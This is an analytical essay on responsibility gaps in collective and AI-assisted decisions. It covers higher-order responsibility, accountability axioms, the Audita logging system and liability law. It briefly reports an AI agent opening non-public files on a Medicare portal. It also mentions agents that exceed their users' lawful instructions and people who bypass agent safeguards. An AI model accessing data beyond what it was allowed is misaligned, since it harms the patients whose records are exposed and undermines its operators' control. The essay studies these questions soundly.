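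In a later paper (2018), Braham and van Hees studied committees that judge an option by several criteria. Suppose three hospital managers are deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, which has to be accurate, secure and affordable. They vote separately on whether it meets each requirement. One manager thinks the system is inaccurate, another thinks it is insecure, and the third thinks it costs too much. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the hospital buys a system that all three managers think it should reject.

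No manager could have guaranteed a different result, because the other two could always outvote her. According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees therefore used a looser definition, based on whether a person failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. They also wanted to avoid *fragmentation*, where different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. They proved that a procedure of this type can avoid both voids and fragmentation only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision.

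### Two factories and a river

Jiang and Naumov return to the stricter definition and apply it to a version of Halpern's polluted river. Two factories, A and B, can each dump all their pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If A has 20 kg, B has 10 kg and both dump, only A is responsible, since it could have saved the fish whatever B did. If each has 10 kg, the fish die only if both dump, and then both are responsible.

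Now suppose each factory has 20 kg, so that either can kill the fish alone. If they choose at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so nobody is responsible whenever the fish die. The result changes if B chooses after A and sees what A did:

| A | B | Fish | Responsible if they choose together | Responsible if B chooses second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | Live | – | – |
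| Holds back | Dumps | Die | Nobody | B |
| Dumps | Holds back | Die | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | Nobody | Nobody |

If A holds back, B knows it can save the fish, so B is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, B cannot save the fish and so is not responsible. A is not responsible either, because holding back would not have guaranteed the fish's survival. The void has therefore shrunk to the two cases in which A dumps.

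A could have avoided this void, though. If it had held back, the fish could have died only through B's choice, and B would have been responsible. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A *second-order responsible*, which means responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. In their example from academic conferences, a reviewer who doesn't review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If the committee's chair never assigned a reviewer, nobody is responsible for it, but the chair is responsible for that void.

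Responsibility can reach a third order if we add a third factory, C, which also has 20 kg and chooses last. If only C dumps, it is responsible in the ordinary way. If A holds back and B dumps, B is second-order responsible. If A dumps, only A could have made sure that someone would be responsible at the first or second order, so A is third-order responsible.

Jiang and Naumov prove that this always works when *n* parties each act once in a fixed order, each party sees all the earlier choices, and at least one combination of choices avoids the harm. The void of order *n* is then empty, so for every possible harm somebody is responsible at some order up to *n*.

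The proof works backwards from the last party. Take any combination of choices that avoids the harm. If everyone before the last party has followed it, the last party can complete it, so she is responsible if she causes the harm instead. If everyone before the second-to-last party has followed it, the second-to-last party can follow it too, and then either there is no harm or the last party is responsible. So if the second-to-last party departs from it, and the result is a harm for which nobody is responsible at the first order, she is second-order responsible. The same reasoning applies to each earlier party, back to the first, whose options do not depend on any earlier choice.

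The main alternative is *group responsibility*, which usually falls on the smallest group that could together have prevented the outcome. If A holds back and the other two factories dump, that group is B and C. Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility because it holds only B responsible, so it does not leave B and C to blame each other. But C also dumped 20 kg of pollutant, and the fact that B acted before C seems a weak reason to single out B. C could say the fish were already doomed, the same excuse the fishermen gave for overfishing.

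It can be hard to work out how many orders a procedure needs. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether the void of order *d* is empty is complete for the complexity class Π(2d+1), so it is as hard as any question of the form "for every X there is a Y such that for every Z…" with 2d + 1 alternating "for every" and "there is" clauses. Their result applies to procedures described compactly by a logical formula. Twenty parties with two options each have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of choices, and listing them all may take longer than stating the rule. If every combination is already laid out as a tree, however, Shi shows that a computer can check for voids in time polynomial in the tree's size, and a clinic with three parties could do the check by hand.

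### A person who can decide either way

A designer who does not want to rely on higher orders might ask which procedures have no voids in the ordinary sense. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) answers this for yes/no decisions in which the parties may act several times and several may act at once.

One example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President has to give the order, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. But suppose an enemy has attacked and the President fails to order a response. Nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys, and neither officer could have launched the missiles alone.

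Naumov and Tao call someone a *dictator* at a point in the procedure if she can guarantee either answer from there. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every possible sequence of moves passes through a point where someone is a dictator. They prove that when everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no voids if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

The name makes the result sound worse than it is. In another of their examples, a dean can decide a question herself or leave it to a committee of three, who vote by paper ballot. The dean is a dictator at the start because she could settle the question either way, so she is responsible even for decisions the committee makes. The committee members are never responsible, since none can determine the majority alone. This may be a fair account of a dean who uses a committee to avoid an unpopular decision.

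The condition is also strict because somebody has to be responsible for both answers. A designer who worries only about unwanted launches could accept the missile rule, under which three people are responsible for every launch. The result also does not hold if there is a third option. Suppose a manager shortlists two of three suppliers and a clinician chooses between them. The clinician is always responsible for the choice, because she could have picked the other supplier on the list. But neither she nor the manager can guarantee that any particular supplier wins, so there is no dictator.

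The opposite of a void is *diffusion of responsibility*, where more than one party is responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, give the example of a bill that the US President vetoes and Congress then fails to override. Either could have made the bill law, so each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao prove that, if the parties act in turn and see all earlier moves, only elected dictatorships, where the parties choose one of themselves to decide alone, can avoid diffusion entirely. With two parties, one has to be the dictator from the start.

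Removing a void, where nobody is responsible for a failure, can create diffusion, where more than one person is. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men that must send a man and a woman in matching costumes to an opening ceremony. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently and no pair matches, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both men are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

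However, it isn't obvious that designers should try to avoid diffusion. The missile rule spreads responsibility for a launch over three people because each of them can stop it. Similarly, adding a second doctor who can order a scan makes a hospital less likely to miss a tumour, and most patients would probably accept that this also gives the first doctor someone else to blame.

### Whether a void is a responsibility gap

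In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov describe three uses of "responsibility gap": for decisions by AI systems that lack moral agency, for cases where a group is responsible but its members are not, and for outcomes of a decision procedure for which no individual is responsible. They place their work under the third use, which distinguishes it from the debate about machines. Naumov and Tao make a similar distinction.

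Voids and responsibility gaps can occur without each other. Suppose both factories have 20 kg of pollutant and choose at the same time whether to dump it. A does and B does not. A's pollutant alone kills the fish, yet nobody is counterfactually responsible, because B might have dumped too. If A's managers knew what 20 kg would do, they are culpable, so there is a void without a responsibility gap.

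In the tumour case, by contrast, any one of the three parties could have saved the patient whatever the others did, so all three are counterfactually responsible and there is no void. But if the developer took proper care and the clinician could not judge the slide, there may still be nobody who deserves blame.

The definition sometimes makes a surprising person responsible. In their paper on diffusion, Jiang and Naumov tell a story about Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. In their model, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on, while the lorry driver is not responsible because he could no longer stop. The model begins at the yellow light, so it leaves out whether the lorry had been following too closely, which most people would want to know.

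These verdicts arise because the definition depends only on whether someone could have prevented the outcome, not on whether we could reasonably expect her to. For cases where people lack information, Naumov and Tao add something like the epistemic condition, requiring that a responsible party also knew which strategy would work. If Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob draws the short one, he could have avoided it by taking the other, but he couldn't have known which was which. With this requirement, they find that the link between voids and dictators is looser. A procedure is free of voids if each course of the decision includes someone who knows how to bring about either answer, but some procedures without such a person are also free of voids.

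Their requirement does not excuse the clinician, because she knew she could prevent an untreated tumour by ordering a scan for everyone. But if we describe the bad outcome as a wrong decision, meaning either an untreated tumour or an unnecessary scan, she is in Bob's position. The right choice then depends on a slide she can't read, so she is not responsible, though a pathologist who could read it would be.

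### When a machine makes the decisive move

The theorems treat every party as able to bear responsibility, so the responsible party they guarantee can be a machine. Suppose a manager controls factory A and a learning system controls factory B, with 20 kg of pollutant at each. The manager chooses first and doesn't dump. The system then dumps its pollutant and the fish die. The system could have prevented this, so it is responsible and there is no void. But if premise 4 is right and the system cannot be culpable, we have nobody to blame.

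We could instead keep the system's choices in the model but exclude the system from the parties that can be responsible. Then nobody is responsible for the dead fish. The manager is not second-order responsible either, since she had already done the only thing she could, and it did not ensure that anyone would be responsible. The void now includes every case in which the fish die, and it stays the same size at every order. The theorem guaranteeing that someone is always responsible no longer applies.

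We can repair the backward argument if the humans, acting together, could have guaranteed safety whatever the machines did. The proof then uses a safe plan for the humans in place of a safe combination of everyone's choices, and it shows that for every possible harm, at least one human is responsible at some order. If the humans could not have guaranteed safety, the machines can always act in a way that leads to a harm for which no human is responsible at any order.

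This condition is easy to meet if the model includes the decision to build or install the machine. The owner of factory B could have left the system switched off and held back the pollutant herself. But if that option is enough to make her responsible, she is responsible for everything the system does, and by the same reasoning a burglar's parents are responsible for his burglaries. Including such an option removes the void, but we still have to ask whether the owner should have used it.

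Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for machines' actions should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This could make sense as a legal rule. But it doesn't settle who deserves blame. It relabels the gap by the test proposed earlier, because the owner would be responsible only by stipulation.

Second-order responsibility comes closer to something philosophers care about. Suppose a hospital director lets a machine decide which patients get a scan, knowing that nobody will be culpable if it makes a mistake. We can ask whether she was entitled to do that. Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons on similar grounds. If he is right, whoever deploys one may deserve blame for leaving nobody to answer for the deaths it causes. They would not be culpable for any particular death, but they would still be at fault, and we could identify that fault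 before anyone died.

### Giving the last move to someone who can use it

The logicians' results are probably most useful to people who design procedures. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov give traffic rules as an example. "Give way" signs and priority to the right determine which driver decides last at a junction, so a particular driver is responsible if the cars collide. This works because that driver can usually see the other car and has time to brake.

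Making decisions in a fixed order does not by itself guarantee that someone is responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can be granted clemency only if a clemency board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses to support an innocent prisoner and he is executed, Jiang and Naumov find that nobody is counterfactually responsible, since the board could not have guaranteed that the governor would agree, and the governor had no power to overrule the board. The same problem would arise if the governor decided first and refused. A state could fix this by allowing the governor to grant clemency without the board's support.

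The person with the last move therefore needs the power to prevent the harm, knowledge of which action would prevent it (as the straws show), and enough time to act. The theorems do not account for how long an action takes, so a model might include a driver's option to take over from a self-driving car half a second before a crash. If she could not really take over that quickly, the option does not belong in the model, and the conclusion that there is no responsibility void is mistaken.

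In the tumour case, the clinic could send every "clear" report and its image to a pathologist elsewhere. She would have a day to examine the image and could order a scan before the patient went home. If she approved reports without looking at the images and missed an obvious tumour, she would be culpable, because she controlled the decision and could have known the report was wrong. Neither reason depends on a formal definition, so the procedure would close the gap in that case. If she looked carefully and still missed the tumour, she might not deserve blame.

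If the expert had to check every report, the system would not replace her as intended. A procedure that takes less of her time would send her only the reports for which the system estimates a risk above 1 per cent. She would examine the slide of the patient with an estimated risk of 3 per cent, but a patient with an estimated risk of 0.5 per cent would go home without anyone checking his slide, so nobody at the clinic could catch an error.

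But somebody has to choose the 1 per cent threshold, and that person decides which patients go unchecked. She is a good candidate for second-order responsibility. Unlike a clinician examining a slide, she can take weeks over the decision and use test results from thousands of patients. We can blame her if she set the threshold carelessly or only to save money.

### The Accountability Horizon

A preprint from April 2026 claims that no such redesign can work once machines are autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another. They propose four axioms for assigning shares of responsibility for a type of outcome:

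- *Attributability*: a party gets a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: a party's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one party's share reaches some minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The axioms are supposed to conflict when two conditions hold. First, the group must contain a loop of influence that includes both humans and machines. In one example with a three-member loop, a diagnostic model informs a system that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendations, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model.

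The machines in such loops must also be sufficiently autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two quantities between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest product among the machines must exceed 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of members in the smallest loop. This threshold, which they call the Accountability Horizon, is about 0.67 for a loop of three. The lowest product in the medical example is well below it, at 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175.

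The proof limits each member's share of responsibility, then adds up the shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest product, because each member's prediction depends on a machine that member cannot fully predict. By the foreseeability bound, each member's share is at most 1 − Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga also argue that some outcomes depend only on members of the loop, so nobody else can have a share. For such an outcome, if Λ is 0.7 and the loop has three members, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is unassigned.

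Tibebu and Shemtaga checked this on 3,000 randomly generated groups. Among groups with a loop, the leftover was positive whenever the group was above the threshold and zero whenever it was below. But they calculated the leftover with the formula from the proof, which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold, so the check could hardly have failed. They acknowledge that it tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

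The arithmetic in the last step is correct, but the conflict has little to do with autonomy or loops. The foreseeability bound caps each party's share of responsibility at the probability that party gave the harm, and many harms are improbable. In the tumour case, suppose the developer and the clinician each put the probability of an untreated tumour at 0.01, and the system puts it at 0.03. Their shares can add up to at most 0.05, which leaves at least 95 per cent of the responsibility unassigned. This case has no loop, yet Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that groups without loops can satisfy all four axioms however autonomous their machines are. To prove that the axioms are compatible below the threshold, they assume that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1. They attribute this assumption to the NESS test, but that is a test of causation and implies nothing about how well people can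 foresee an outcome.

The limit of 1 − Λ is doubtful too. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little information one party has about another's choices, but a choice can be easy to predict without such information. Suppose a trading program forms its beliefs independently and makes a trade its supervisor would not approve on 99 days out of 100. Its Λ is 0.99, so the limit implies that nobody can give such a trade the next day a probability above 0.01, yet anyone who knew the program's record would give it 0.99.

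The claim that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome also has a problem. Its proof relies on the members' equations staying unchanged when we intervene on an outsider, but an outsider's action can be an input to those equations. For example, a nurse outside the loop who enters the wrong age for a patient can change the diagnostic model's output. The developer who released the model and the manager who connected it to the others may not appear as parties, although a defender of human accountability would probably consider them first.

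Even with a sound proof, she could reject two of the axioms. She would probably accept attributability as a condition on culpability, and the proof does not use non-vacuity. But the foreseeability bound would limit a drunk driver's share of responsibility for a death to the small probability that he would kill someone, even if he was the only person at fault. Foresight matters to whether he deserves blame, but it doesn't follow that the probability limits his share. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound by citing the legal idea of proportional causation, but that idea concerns the probability that a defendant *caused* a harm, which can be 1 even if the harm was very unlikely beforehand.

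She could reject completeness, like the Shapley value's efficiency axiom, because some harms are nobody's fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance, and that courts have refused to leave part of a harm unallocated. They cite joint and several liability, but under that rule each of two wrongdoers can be liable for the whole harm, so their shares would add up to 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider requiring only that the shares add up to a number γ below 1, which raises the threshold to 1 − γ/m, or about 0.83 for γ = 0.5 and a loop of three.

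Some of their practical advice is reasonable even without the theorem. They suggest preventing AI agents from observing and adapting to human reviewers' responses while a decision is under way, so that the reviewer has a fixed report to judge and clearly moves last. Their claim that more transparency cannot solve the problem is easier to misread, because they define a machine's autonomy partly by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. A tool that showed a physician more of what the diagnostic model had inferred would therefore count as reducing the model's autonomy. By their own account, enough transparency of this kind could bring a group back below the threshold.

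## From a causal finding to someone who answers for the harm

An investigator could tell the patient's family that the release, the report and the clinician's acceptance each caused the tumour to go untreated. That finding doesn't oblige anyone to explain, apologise, pay or change anything. Making someone answer for the harm also requires a duty that applied at the time, a person or firm that bore it, and a record that shows whether they met it.

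### A duty, a bearer and a record

A causal model can describe a system with no people in it, but Kacianka and Pretschner argue that an accountable system needs an agent, meaning a natural or legal person who was committed to acting in a certain way and could affect the outcome. They argue that it also needs a principal who can demand an explanation from that agent, and enough logged data to reconstruct what happened.

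Definitions of accountability differ in what the principal may do next. Bovens allows the forum to judge the actor's conduct. Under the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's definition, which Kacianka and Pretschner also use, the principal has the right to sanction the agent for failing to give an account. A developer who gave the family a full and honest account of a reckless decision would have done everything Lindberg's definition requires, but she would still be culpable.

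Kacianka and Pretschner apply their method to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road. The software had repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was distracted. The police at first blamed Herzberg for crossing illegally. Volvo, which had built the car, said its collision-avoidance system would have prevented the crash if Uber hadn't switched it off. The maker of the laser sensor said the sensor could detect a pedestrian but didn't determine when the car braked.

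Kacianka and Pretschner compare three possible designs for such a car. In one, the driver can take over at any time; in another, the software can override her; and in the last, she cannot influence the car at all. A causal model of the last design has no arrow from the driver to the car's path, so she can't be accountable for the collision. Although a missing arrow can clear someone, the presence of an arrow isn't enough to show fault. If Volvo was right, Uber's decision to switch off the collision-avoidance system was a cause of the death, just as the driver's inattention was. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She was easy to identify and had a clear duty to watch the road, but that does not make her the person most to blame.

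### How Audita reaches a verdict

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system meant to supply both the record and the causal finding. They designed it for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors who send one another instructions, as in an automated warehouse.

Every message carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages the author acted on, and a statement of its intended effect. At regular intervals, the system seals the recent messages by computing a short code from all of them and linking it to the previous code. Changing a message later would change the code, and the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold copies of the original. Deleting a message leaves a visible gap.

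When something goes wrong, the operator defines the harmful outcome, and Audita looks for its causes in three steps:

1. *Gate*: discard any message whose intended effect never happened or never reached the outcome. An order to move a crate drops out if a safety lock blocked it.
2. *Grade*: apply the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining messages, and give each cause the adapted degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of variables we have to change or hold fixed. Each party gets the highest degree of any cause that includes one of its messages.
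3. *Replay*: run the incident again without the supposed cause, and report the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls.

In the clinic with two diagnostic systems, each system again gets a degree of 1/2. If someone had deleted one of the reports, Audita would give the other system a range from 1/2 to 1, because the remaining evidence would not rule out that it acted alone.

Failures to act are harder to deal with, because a model could include countless things that nobody did. Audita includes an omission only if somebody had a registered duty to act. Du and Chen test it on accidents in which a robot starts up during maintenance and hits a worker because nobody sent the order to halt it first. Audita counts the supervisor's silence as a possible cause because sending that order was the supervisor's job, but it leaves out the silence of a clerk who had no such duty. Duties therefore affect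 which causes an investigator looks for, as well as whom she blames.

Audita's final verdict has the four parts of a negligence claim: which duties each party had, which ones it breached, whether the breach made a difference, and how bad the harm was. Under Audita, a party is culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause of the harm. An agent that skipped a required check but had no effect on the accident is found in breach but not culpable for the harm.

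### Testing Audita

Du and Chen's first test used a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems. One model planned the work, three solved the problem separately, another combined their answers, and the last checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults in the team's work and expected few failures to have joint causes. But 138 of the 145 failures involved both a solver that made a mistake and the model that combined the answers, which would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty. Methods that name a single culprit would miss one of the two.

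The second test used simulated factory accidents, modelled partly on 42 public records of robot accidents. The table gives the error for each test, which is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility a method reported and the correct ones, so 0 is a perfect score.

| Method | Mathematics team | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
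| Remove one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

In 300 further accidents that nobody caused, Audita assigned blame to no one, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though they could answer "none". Forged messages did not change Audita's verdicts, but when Du and Chen removed the signatures and repeated the forgeries, the analysis identified an innocent party as responsible in all 450 trials.

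These results are less impressive than they look because the correct answers came from the same definition that Audita uses, which combines Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility with a breach of duty. A perfect score therefore shows that Audita computes its own definition reliably, but not that the definition is good. The Shapley value scores lower partly because it measures something else. Du and Chen also acknowledge that all their evidence is simulated, with no physical robots or commercial systems.

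Audita also has practical limits. It needs to rerun the incident, which is difficult when a company depends on a model hosted by someone else. On a collection of old logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 41 per cent of the time, no better than language models given the same logs. Checking 14 possible causes took about a minute, and each additional cause roughly doubled the time. When 31 per cent of the agents' coordination took place outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of their responsibility but did not assign any wrongly.

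Companies might not keep such records unless they have to. Du and Chen write that the EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events. But an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### What Audita means by "culpable"

Du and Chen claim that Audita addresses two of the four responsibility gaps, those in culpability and public accountability, by producing the evidence that both kinds of responsibility require. The claim about public accountability is fairly convincing. If a health authority could not explain what happened in a clinic, it and its critics would at least have a record to check, although someone would still have to be obliged to give an explanation.

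The claim about culpability is weaker. Suppose the clinic uses Audita, and the diagnostic system has a registered duty to report "refer" whenever it estimates the risk of a missed tumour at 0.05 or more. It estimated this patient's risk at 0.03, so it complied with its duty when it did not report "refer". The clinician's duty was to follow the report, and she did. Under Audita, both would count as causes of the untreated tumour and neither would be culpable, the result that worried Matthias.

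Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who met their duties and convict everyone whose wrong output caused harm. Someone who makes an honest mistake that causes harm belongs to both groups, so we would have to clear and convict the same party.

If the clinic had set the limit at 0.02, the system would have breached its duty, and Audita would call it culpable. But the system would understand no more about what it had done than under the other limit, so by the test proposed earlier the verdict would relabel the gap. Du and Chen found in their experiments that changing the standard while keeping the causal facts the same reversed 69.8 per cent of culpability verdicts. Whoever registers the duties therefore has a great deal of power, and a company could protect itself by registering duties that are easy to meet.

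The developer may not appear in the record, because Audita logs the messages of the parties at work when the accident happens, and she decided how much to test the system months earlier. An investigator would need her test results and emails to find out whether she was careless. Du and Chen intend their verdicts as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, which seems more defensible than treating them as findings of blame.

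One protection for innocent people does carry over to ordinary cases. Suppose a malicious program cancels a patient's scan whenever a nurse sends a routine message, and otherwise does nothing. Her message is a but-for cause of the missed scan, and no signature or seal can change that. Du and Chen ran 600 attacks of this general type. The victim was a genuine cause every time, but Audita never classified the victim as culpable, and it always identified the attacker. This follows almost directly from Audita's definition of culpability, which requires a breach.

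### Liability without fault

The law can make somebody pay without settling any of this. Under *strict liability*, a person or firm has to compensate the victim even if they took proper care. Under *vicarious liability*, one party has to pay for another's wrong.

Vicarious liability is an old way to deal with agents that cannot be sued. *Operational Agency* describes how Roman masters answered for the business dealings of slaves, who had no legal personhood. A master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but for other deals he was liable only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage. A legislature could similarly make companies set aside a fund for each AI agent. Extending an employer's liability to AI is harder, because an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong. Somebody would have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by a machine, for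 instance by comparing its report with what a competent pathologist would have written.

The EU has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they have to consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release.

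Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove negligence. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

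The patient's family might still lose, because the diagnostic system counts as defective only if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A system with a disclosed miss rate of one tumour in a hundred may well meet that standard. Although the rule doesn't require fault, the manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can restrict this defence.

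The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. A family that wants to show the developer was negligent therefore has to rely on national law.

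### Tracing fault through an AI agent

Two legal proposals from 2026 aim to hold the people behind an AI agent responsible for the harm it causes. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can reply that the product has many legitimate uses.

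The article proposes that courts examine three features of the AI as indirect evidence about people. The AI's pursuit of goals would be treated as evidence of intent, its ability to predict results as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of care. A causal graph would then connect these features to developers, deployers and users. The safety features seem the best evidence, because somebody chose to include them or leave them out. The AI's goals are weaker evidence, since training may have produced goals that nobody wanted, and a court that treated them as the developer's intent could blame her for a purpose she never had.

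Krook considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people through online job platforms. For example, a worker might deliver a package without knowing what is in it, for an agent that has gone beyond its user's lawful instructions. Krook proposes intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, and strict liability for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge. Developers would face strict liability and corporate-governance offences for public harm and systemic risks.

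A person who deliberately disables a safeguard is a good candidate for blame, so an offence based on intent could identify real culpability. Strict liability is harder to justify in criminal law than in compensation, because a conviction marks someone as a wrongdoer. Limiting it to commonly known risks helps, since most people who ran such a risk should have known better. But it would still convict someone with a good excuse, and her conviction would label her responsible without closing the responsibility gap.

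*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives a simpler rule. Whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused, and an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. Burgess adds that responsibility could extend to the agent itself where tracing it further becomes impractical. In the tumour case, the first part of the rule makes the clinician responsible for accepting the report because she was free to reject it, even though she couldn't tell that she should.

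### Taking responsibility for a harm that was not one's fault

Some philosophers look for a kind of responsibility between paying compensation and deserving blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals are *morally entangled* with the systems they design, and that this connection requires them to take responsibility for the harm a system does, even though they are not blameworthy for it. A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window seems to be in a similar position. The parent may have supervised the child properly, but still shouldn't treat the damage as someone else's concern.

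Goetze criticises earlier writers for working around the responsibility gap without answering the philosophical question. He answers that the developer has a moral duty to respond to the family, for example by explaining and trying to make amends. Since he accepts that she is blameless, he doesn't claim to have found the culpability that Matthias thought was missing. If she refused, she might deserve blame for the refusal, but that would be a separate wrong, committed after the tumour had gone untreated.

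In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) asks whether people can become responsible simply by saying so, much as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. He thinks people can make themselves *answerable* for a harm this way, before or after it happens, but he denies that they can take on blame, which Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" would require. A hospital director who said "I will answer for this" would then owe the family an explanation.

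This seems right about answerability, since we can take on a duty to explain by promising to, even if we foresaw nothing. But if nobody volunteers, the family has no one to ask on Kiener's account, whereas on Goetze's they have grounds for complaint against the developer who stays silent.

| Route | What it supplies | Whether it makes someone culpable for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A duty to compensate, without fault | No |
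| Vicarious liability | A duty to pay for another party's wrong | No, any blame stays with the wrongdoer |
| Moral entanglement | A moral duty to respond and take responsibility | No, Goetze accepts that the professional is blameless |
| Taking answerability | A duty to explain, accepted voluntarily | No, Kiener rejects taking on blame at will |

### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident is the subject of a parliamentary hearing in October 2026.

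The causal finding is simple in such a case, since the files would have stayed closed if the agent had not opened them. But the agent can't answer for this in a way that would satisfy a patient whose records were involved. Questions about what it was doing there have to go to the company that ran it, and questions about how the files were protected to whoever ran the portal. Each probably holds a different part of the record of what happened.

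A parliamentary hearing is a forum in Bovens's sense, so it can supply public accountability. But it is not a trial, and a company can explain itself fully, or even apologise, without showing that any of its staff deserve blame. Establishing culpability would require showing that particular people knew or should have known that the agent might open such files, and that they had a reasonable way to prevent it. The access alone is not good evidence of this, but similar incidents in earlier tests would be.

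Compensation might also be difficult to get. The EU's new directive doesn't apply in Australia, and even under it, an invasion of privacy does not by itself count as damage. A patient whose files were exposed but who suffered no injury or other loss the directive lists would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

### What victims need

An obvious objection is that all these arrangements leave blame unassigned. The family could receive compensation from the manufacturer, an explanation from the hospital and an apology from the developer, and still feel that somebody should be to blame. For Sparrow, it would not be enough for an army to pay the relatives of the surrendering soldiers and publish the aircraft's logs, because nobody would have been held responsible for the deaths.

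A defender can reply that victims and the public mostly need compensation, an explanation and some assurance that the same thing won't happen again. None of these requires a culprit. Looking for one may even make them harder to provide, because people who fear blame have a reason to hide what they know. Du and Chen mention a method of accident analysis that avoids blame for the sake of learning, and they say Audita's records could support it.

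This reply is convincing for the missed tumour if everyone took proper care, since the family would then be wrong to blame anyone. It is less convincing where nobody has checked whether people took care. A manufacturer that pays promptly under a no-fault rule may never have to show anyone its test results, and a reckless developer would then escape the blame she deserves. So a no-fault arrangement should still give somebody the power to investigate fault.

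The reply also assumes that victims will actually get what it offers. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, studied why accountability for AI fails. They analysed 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, 7 legal and 7 a mixture of social and technical. They identified nine kinds of reason, in three groups:

- *Structural*: too many people and firms share the work, the party in question can't be sanctioned, or the rules are unclear or unknown to those they apply to.
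- *Technological*: nobody can trace how the system reached its output, the system changes or works too fast for people to oversee, or it lacks the moral capacities that accountability requires.
- *Normative*: people shift blame to others or to the machine, describe AI as beyond human control, or put profit first.

People who build AI systems are often unaware of the professional standards that are supposed to guide them, a problem that came up in the interviews but not in the papers. If so, writing more standards will not help much by itself. The interviewees came from a project with a broader purpose, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for healthcare, which has different rules.

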